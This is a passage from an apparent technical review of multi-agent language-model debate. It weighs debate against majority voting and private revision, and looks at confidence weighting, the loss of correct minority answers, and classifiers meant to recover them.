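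The counting model gives a correct answer no more weight than a wrong one. I think this, rather than whether any agent starts out correct, is what separates the two theories. In the three-agent example, at least one agent starts out correct in 26 of 27 cases, and the average belief still doesn't change.

Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds on tasks that included judging other models' responses and answering questions. The table shows debate's lead over the initial vote in percentage points. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything involve images, so the researchers used the vision version of Qwen for them.

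| Benchmark | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |
| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| MLLM-Judge | +1.1 | −0.5 | – | +1.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 0.0 | −0.8 | – | +2.3 |

Debate was ahead in 15 of the 22 comparisons, behind in six and level in one. The average lead was only 0.3 points, and most individual differences were smaller than the standard errors. Gemini, however, gained on all six benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average, as one would expect if a stronger model is better at recognising a sound argument. But Gemini was not tested revising its answers privately, so it may simply have benefited from trying again.

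### Giving correct answers more weight

One way to favour correct answers is to have agents report their confidence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the counting model so that an answer adds more counts when the agent giving it is more confident. They prove that if confidence is correlated with correctness, the expected belief in the correct answer rises.

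Suppose that in the example with counts (2, 1), each correct answer adds 2 counts and each wrong one adds 1. One round then raises the average belief from 66.7% to 73.6%. An ordinary vote after the round is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% before the round.

But the initial vote could use the same confidence signal. If correct votes counted double there too, with ties broken at random, the initial vote would be right 85.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% when they count double after the debate. In this example, a trustworthy confidence score adds 11.1 points without any discussion, and the discussion adds another 3.3. The baseline for a debate that uses confidence should therefore be a vote that also uses it.

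Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to report their confidence accurately and consider their peers' confidence. The researchers ran five-agent debates for five rounds, using the same two base models as Choi and colleagues. Ordinary debate scored lower than the initial vote in 11 of 16 comparisons. Debate between the trained agents scored higher than the initial vote in 15, with an average gain of 1.9 points across all 16.

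However, the vote came from untrained agents. The training also rewarded correct answers, so the trained agents might have done better in a vote too. As a partial control, the researchers trained other agents to combine answers without rewarding accurate confidence, and started them from more varied answers. The paper reports that the confidence-trained agents beat these other agents on every benchmark, but by its own figures they were ahead in only 11 of the 16 comparisons. Accurate confidence probably helps, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from discussion.

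Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether agents respond to good arguments. They took saved debates in which the initial answers included a correct and a wrong one, and showed an agent a peer's reasoning for one or the other. They removed every stated answer and every reference to an option from the reasoning, and matched the correct and wrong versions in length. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the odds the model assigned to the right answer were at least seven times as high with the correct reasoning as with the wrong reasoning. This held for two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on both GPQA and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

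That is hard to reconcile with a model in which every answer counts equally. Still, each combination covered only 50 debates, and an agent in a real panel often reads several wrong arguments for each correct one. A correct argument's advantage over a single wrong one may be too small to overcome a majority.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit differed between models. Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over its initial vote, much as the martingale theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of its initial vote across rounds. The difference may come partly from the questions, since the researchers averaged the older model's results over four benchmarks and the newer model's over two.

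They are also among the few to compare debate with a much larger vote. Four agents debating for three rounds wrote 16 responses in all, while the vote used 20 separate answers. Averaged over eight sets of questions, debate beat the vote by 3.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.9 for OLMo-3-7B.

Each lead depends heavily on one set of 60 questions. For Qwen, questions about moral scenarios account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points. Debate scored 50% on them and the vote 30%, but debate averaged 68% on the same questions in five later runs, so scores on them are far from stable. For OLMo, leaving out the accounting questions reduces the lead to 0.7 points.

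Extra rounds did help Qwen3-4B in another test. Zhao and colleagues decided each panel's answer by a vote, with a model as judge to break ties. Across four kinds of panel and five benchmarks, this method scored 76.45% on the initial answers, hardly better than the plain vote's 76.09%. It scored 78.34% after two rounds of debate and 78.52% after three, so the judge wasn't responsible for the gain. But the agents had both read their peers' answers and tried again, and the test didn't separate the effects of the two.

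### Debate against private revision

The experiment by Hao and colleagues can separate the effects of voting and discussion because it included private revision alongside debate. The table gives accuracy and cost over all 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. Only the 1,040 disputed questions went to a second round, so the later rows cost less than debating every question would.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
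| --- | --- | --- |
| One GPT-4o agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Initial vote of five | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after private revision | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading bare answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading full reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Full debate scored 1.1 points higher than the initial vote, but private revision alone produced the same gain. Private revision corrected 130 wrong majorities and turned 75 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 55 questions. Moving from private revision to full debate changed 214 outcomes, 107 for the better and 107 for the worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is plus or minus 0.59 points, so discussion might have a small effect in either direction. Debate also used 57% more tokens.

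Reading peers' reasoning made the average agent more accurate but didn't improve the vote. One likely reason is that many of the agents that improved were joining a majority that was already correct. That raises the average agent's score without changing the panel's answer.

Wynn and colleagues compared only the votes before and after debate, so their results can't separate the effect of peers from the effect of a second attempt either. Neither can the main counts by Li and colleagues, whose open models gained 8.5 points over the initial vote, a gain that could have come from second attempts. In a small control on 200 questions, Qwen3-8B got three questions right only with debate and another three only with private revision.

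Their larger follow-up at first seems to show the opposite. Li and colleagues started peer debate and private revision from the same saved answers. In private revision, each agent received the usual debate prompt, but with only its own previous response in it. Peer debate was 1.44 to 4.81 points more accurate across 12 multiple-choice settings.

Most of this lead depends on how one counts ties. Private revision produced fewer wrong collapses but left more panels undecided, and the researchers scored every undecided panel as wrong. Suppose three agents answer B, C and D, and B is correct. A user who picks one at random has a one in three chance of being right, so the panel should get 1/3 of a point instead of 0. With ties scored this way, the result ranged from a lead of 1.62 points for debate to a lead of 0.38 points for private revision.

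Giving credit for ties seems fairer if the system has to give an answer, since it can easily break a tie at random. Scoring ties as wrong makes sense if an undecided panel is useless, for instance because a person then has to step in. The advantage of debate is small and uncertain when ties get credit, but it grows to a few points when they count as wrong, because debate leaves fewer panels undecided.

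Debate's lead over private revision varied widely across the eleven tests with reasoning models. With Qwen3-14B on MATH, debate got one more of the 1,324 questions right than private revision did. With gpt-oss-20b on the same questions, it got 50 more right, a lead of 3.8 points. In seven of the eleven tests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Undecided panels count as wrong here too, so part of the lead may again come from debate leaving fewer panels undecided.

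### When talk adds something

Discussion can help panels that start without a majority. In Li and colleagues' tests on MATH, gpt-oss-20b turned 54% of its initial ties into correct majorities and R1-Distill-Llama-8B turned 44%. Picking one of three different answers at random would be right at most a third of the time, so debate did better than chance unless unreadable answers caused many of the ties. But on MMLU-Pro, the figure for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was only 24%. Models that revised their answers privately, without discussion, would presumably resolve some ties too.

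Discussion also seems more useful on hard questions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ordinary debate usually did worse than the vote, but it did better for both models on GPQA and formal logic, the hardest sets for a single agent. The agents gave more varied answers on harder material, so a panel was more likely to contain something worth discussing. But over more than 26,000 debates, variety alone was a weak predictor of the gain from debating, with a correlation of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

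The researchers also created variety by drawing ten answers and starting the debate from the five that differed most. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Untrained agents that started this way beat a five-answer vote in 11 of 16 comparisons, though a vote over all ten answers would have been a fairer baseline.

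A correct answer from one agent doesn't help the panel if the agents can't recognise it. When Zhao and colleagues had OLMo-3-7B debate competition mathematics, on 3 to 6% of questions at least one agent had a correct answer that the initial vote missed. Yet all four kinds of panel were less accurate after the debate than in their initial vote. These tests used models much weaker than current frontier models, which may well be better at judging one another's arguments.

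Debate can improve the majority vote and still lose correct answers that some agents held at the start. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B debated 300 questions for five rounds. At round 0, the vote was right on 217 questions and at least one agent was right on 252, which left 35 where a correct minority could have changed the result. After five rounds, the vote was right on 229, a gain of 12. But the number of questions with at least one correct agent had also fallen to 229, so on at least 23 questions, one or more agents started with the correct answer and none held it at the end.

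## What it costs to protect a correct minority

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often saving a correct minority answer could change a panel's result. Three models from different vendors (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and debated for two rounds. The panel was still split two to one on 686 questions after the debate, and the lone agent was correct on 175 of them. Always choosing the correct side in these splits would raise accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

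Those ten points include only correct agents that kept their answers and lost the vote. Agents that gave up a correct answer during the debate aren't among the 175. The prompts probably also left more disagreements unresolved than an ordinary debate would. They included instructions not to change an answer just because others disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini's included an instruction to distrust groupthink. Among the seven judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, hardly any disagreement survived the first round, so there would have been few correct minorities left to rescue after the debate.

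Correct minority answers are hard to protect because the lone agent is usually wrong. If the panel had sided with it in every split, it would have gained 175 correct answers and, by He and colleagues' count, lost 511. Accuracy would have fallen by 19.2 points. The count assumes that the majority was right in all the other splits. The real loss may be smaller, because both sides can be wrong on questions with more than two options, and swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change accuracy.

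### Why stubbornness alone doesn't help

The same problem arises during the debate. Suppose a rule blocks some share of the changes that would lose a correct answer, and some share of the changes that would repair a wrong one. Compared with ordinary debate:

> correct answers gained = share of losses blocked × losses − share of repairs blocked × repairs

If the rule makes all agents equally stubborn, the two shares are the same, and the gain is that share times (losses − repairs). This is positive only when debate does more harm than good. But in that case, blocking every change would be better still, which means not debating at all. So uniform stubbornness is never the best choice: either full debate or no debate beats it, or all three are equally good. (The formula leaves out knock-on effects, such as one agent's firmness encouraging another.)

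To beat both, a rule has to block a larger share of losses than of repairs, so it needs some sign of who is right. Zhao and colleagues found that models respond more to correct reasoning than to wrong reasoning, so they can judge reasoning to some extent without the true answer. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, go too far in arguing that nobody can do this during a debate, but their view explains why they trained their own system on questions with known answers.

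### Locking in correct answers

A rule that uses the answer key can keep agents from abandoning correct answers while still letting them fix wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. Once an agent gave the correct answer, it repeated that response in every later round, while agents with wrong answers kept revising. After five rounds of standard debate, accuracy across seven benchmarks averaged 82.9% with the rule and 70.8% without it. The initial vote, taken before any debate, averaged 76.9%.

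Nobody can use this rule in practice, because choosing which agents to lock requires already knowing the correct answer, which would make the debate unnecessary.

The 82.9% may also overstate the benefit of protecting correct answers, because the lock preserves lucky guesses too. An agent that guessed at random among four options in round 0 and in each of five debate rounds would pick the correct answer at least once 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶), and the lock would then keep that answer. Real agents don't guess afresh each round, so luck probably contributes much less than this, but it always raises accuracy.

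Even with the lock, the panel scored 94% on arithmetic, 5 points below the initial vote. If the lock applied from round 0, three correct agents out of five could never be outvoted, but two could be if the other three started with different wrong answers and then agreed on one. Alternatively, some agents may have abandoned correct answers during the first exchange, before the lock took effect.

Choi and colleagues also tested two rules that use the majority answer as a stand-in for the truth. The first kept an agent's answer if it agreed with the previous round's majority, and the second gave each agent a 30% chance per round of adopting the majority's answer. The rules scored 75.2% and 75.8% after five rounds of standard debate, better than ordinary debate but worse than the initial vote. None of the 12 versions tested beat that vote on average. Nearly all of the first rule's improvement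 over ordinary debate came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where ordinary debate had lost the most accuracy.

These rules protect majorities. If a majority held the same wrong answer for five rounds, the second rule would have only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of leaving a lone correct agent's answer unchanged.

### Keeping the initial vote

The simplest protection is to ignore everything said after round 0. Li and colleagues ran 6,525 debates between copies of four open models. Ignoring the later rounds would have prevented the 251 collapses but also lost the 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points.

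It also does nothing for a correct minority, which can win only through the corrections that the rule gives up.

Some users might still prefer to keep the initial vote, because they mind a collapse more than a missed correction. Both leave the user with a wrong answer, but in a collapse the user has paid for a discussion that spoiled a right one. If a collapse counts as w times as bad as a missed correction, then:

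> keeping the initial vote is worthwhile if w × collapses prevented > corrections lost

The break-even weight is the value of w at which the two sides are equal. For all 6,525 debates, it is 804 / 251, or about 3.2. The table lists it for each model.

| Model | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Break-even weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 98 | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 112 | 174 | 1.6 |
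| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 461 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 71 | 23.7 |
| All four | 251 | 804 | 3.2 |

The overall figure of 3.2 doesn't describe any of the four models well. Someone who considers a collapse twice as bad as a missed correction should skip the debate with Llama or Phi but hold it with either Qwen model. Li and colleagues ask researchers to decide how much worse a collapse is than a missed correction before they choose a rule, so that they can't pick whichever weight makes their favourite rule look good.

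Li and colleagues found little or no gain from a rule that kept the initial vote only in risky debates. They trained a classifier to estimate the risk of collapse from how often agents changed their answers when challenged with eight prepared counterarguments. They then tuned the rule on three of the models and tested it on the fourth, taking each model in turn. The rule never intervened in these tests, because no setting that intervened had produced a gain on the three tuning models. Even when they tuned the rule on the same model they tested, which a real user couldn't do, the largest gain was 0.15 points.

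A cruder version intervened when agents had changed their answers in at least 70% of the challenges. It prevented 97 collapses but lost 280 corrections. That is 2.9 corrections lost for each collapse prevented, only slightly better than the 3.2 from keeping every initial vote. Agents that are easily talked out of their answers seem to give up correct and wrong ones alike.

### A warning sign in round 1

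Since most collapses start in round 1, a change of majority in that round might be a better trigger. Li and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 1,255 debates. When round 1 changed the majority, they returned to the initial one, which prevented 74 collapses but lost 56 corrections. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +3.3.

In this set, keeping every initial vote did even better than the round-1 rule. It prevented 129 collapses and lost 97 corrections, a gain of about 2.5 points. The round-1 rule may have looked good simply because it cancelled part of a harmful debate.

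The harm was probably an artefact, because all 129 collapses came from the four Qwen models whose responses had mostly stopped before reaching an answer. In the other 456 debates, the round-1 rule prevented no collapses and lost 7 corrections. When the researchers reran the four Qwen models with extended reasoning switched off, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections across the whole set.

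### Telling agents to think for themselves

Hao and colleagues tried to prevent losses with a prompt that told GPT-4o agents to re-evaluate the question independently before revising, and not to change an answer merely because others had chosen differently. Agents were to switch only if they could give a concrete reason why their own answer was wrong or incomplete and the alternative was better. They saw their peers' answers but not the reasoning behind them.

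The first test used the answer key to select agents that had started with a correct answer and kept it in private revision, then ranked them by their predicted risk of giving in to a wrong peer. With the prompt, the number that gave in among the 294 at highest risk fell from 155 to 115, and their accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. The prompt had no clear effect on a random group of 294 or on the 294 at lowest risk.

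This test couldn't measure the downside of independence, because it included no wrong agents that the prompt might have kept from switching to the right answer. The prompt is also fairly weak, since 115 of the 294 high-risk agents still gave up their correct answers.

In the second test, the researchers chose agents without using the answer key. They relied on nine measures available at round 0, such as the agent's confidence and the number of peers who shared its answer. These measures predicted fairly well which agents would follow a peer. In a random pair of one agent that did and one that didn't, they ranked the follower higher 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were less accurate at predicting which agents would abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, with a figure of only 66%.

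The researchers then gave the prompt to the 20% of agents most likely to follow a peer and, for comparison, to a random 20%. Each group had 1,040 agent-question pairs. The table shows the reported percentages as counts.

| What changed with the prompt | Agents most likely to follow a peer | Random agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers lost to a peer's wrong answer | 15 fewer | 7 fewer |
| Wrong answers repaired by following a peer | 22 fewer | 16 fewer |
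| Moves from one wrong answer to a peer's other wrong answer | 57 fewer | 15 fewer |
| Accuracy | −0.8 points | −1.1 points |

Neither change in accuracy is distinguishable from zero. In the group most likely to follow a peer, the prompt mainly stopped agents from switching from one wrong answer to another.

That is unsurprising, because agents with little support are the most likely to follow a peer and are also often wrong. In the main experiment, some agents kept their answer in private revision but had no peer who agreed with them. Among these agents, wrong ones outnumbered correct ones by at least 178 to 98, so protecting every isolated agent would protect more wrong answers than correct ones.

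### Looking for clues in the debate record

He and colleagues searched the debates for signs of which side was right. For each of the 686 splits, they recorded 22 features, such as whether the lone agent had kept its position throughout, how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, and how many answers had changed. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by assessing both sides' reasoning without being told the correct answer.

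A classifier built from many small decision trees then estimated the probability that the lone agent was right. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system overturned the majority. The table compares this method with other ways of deciding when to overturn the majority.

| Method | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
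| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Difference in GPT-4o's reasoning scores alone | 7 | 3 | +0.2 |
| Logistic regression on all the features | 24 | 12 | +0.7 |
| Decision-tree classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Perfect chooser | 175 | 0 | +10.0 |

The classifier was right in 39 of the 48 cases where it overturned the vote (81.2%). It left the other 136 correct lone agents outvoted, so it recovered about a sixth of the possible ten points.

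GPT-4o rescued more correct minorities than the classifier did, but it made the panel less accurate. It had some ability to tell when the lone agent was right, overturning 40% of majorities in those cases and 18% in the others. But the other cases were 2.9 times as common, so it overturned more majorities there in total. The classifier overturned 22% of majorities when the lone agent was right and 1.8% otherwise.

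He et al. blame GPT-4o's failure on blind spots it shares with the debating models, but the classifier's caution may explain as much of the difference. They tuned the classifier to act only when it was fairly sure, whereas GPT-4o chose the answer it judged best. When they used a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the classifier did not improve accuracy if that threshold was below about 0.61. A fairer comparison would ask GPT-4o for a probability and tune its threshold in the same way. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and a current model might judge these debates much better.

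The classifier doesn't depend much on GPT-4o's assessments. Without those eight features, it overturned 32 votes correctly and 7 incorrectly, for a gain of 1.4 points.

### How far to trust the classifier's gain

He and colleagues evaluated the classifier by cross-validation, so it never scored a debate it had trained on. But they chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same scores and correct answers they then used to calculate the gain. They tried every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the largest gain, provided it overturned no more than 5% of correct majorities.

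This makes the gain on all six benchmarks less impressive than it sounds. A threshold above every score leaves every answer unchanged, so choosing the best threshold after seeing the results can hardly make them worse.

The table gives the results for each benchmark. "Ranking" is the chance that the classifier scores a split in which the lone agent is right higher than one in which it isn't, so 50% is no better than guessing.

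| Benchmark | Splits | Lone agent correct | Ranking | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 33 | 14 | 82.3% | 5 | 0 |
| CommonSenseQA | 115 | 54 | 61.2% | 3 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 76 | 16 | 95.7% | 11 | 0 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 236 | 49 | 74.6% | 16 | 7 |
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 21 | 68.1% | 3 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 150 | 21 | 58.1% | 1 | 0 |

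The success on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, comes from a single overturned vote. CommonSenseQA has the largest number of lone agents with correct answers, but the classifier can barely identify them, and its net gain there was only one answer.

The classifier's best results are on GSM8K, where arguments are easiest to check, but the panel's vote scored oddly low there. It got 70.8%, whereas GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.2% on GSM8K in Wynn and colleagues' experiments. The questions may have been unusually hard, or a program may have misread some answers and recorded disagreements that weren't real. On the questions outside GSM8K, the classifier overturned 28 votes rightly and 9 wrongly, for a gain of 1.2 points.

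With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain fell from 1.7 points to 1.1, or from 30 questions to about 19. The researchers also chose that threshold afterwards, but thresholds from 0.61 to 0.95 all produced some gain, which is better evidence that the debate record contains a real signal. The researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds and found a gain every time. Those runs all used the same 686 debates, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would do on new debates. He and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that the separate thresholds may be overfitted.

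A user would also need questions with known answers to train the classifier and set its thresholds. He and colleagues tested it only on the benchmarks that supplied its training data, so its accuracy on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on is unknown.

In three of the nine wrongly overturned votes, He and colleagues judged the question ambiguous. In the other six, the lone agent was wrong but behaved much as a correct one would, for instance by keeping its position or offering what looked like independent arguments. GPT-4o-mini was the lone agent in six of the nine cases, and it had instructions not to change its answer unless it found a genuine error in its own reasoning. Standing firm is weaker evidence that an agent is right when the agent does so because of its instructions, so prompts that protect correct minorities could also make them harder to recognise.
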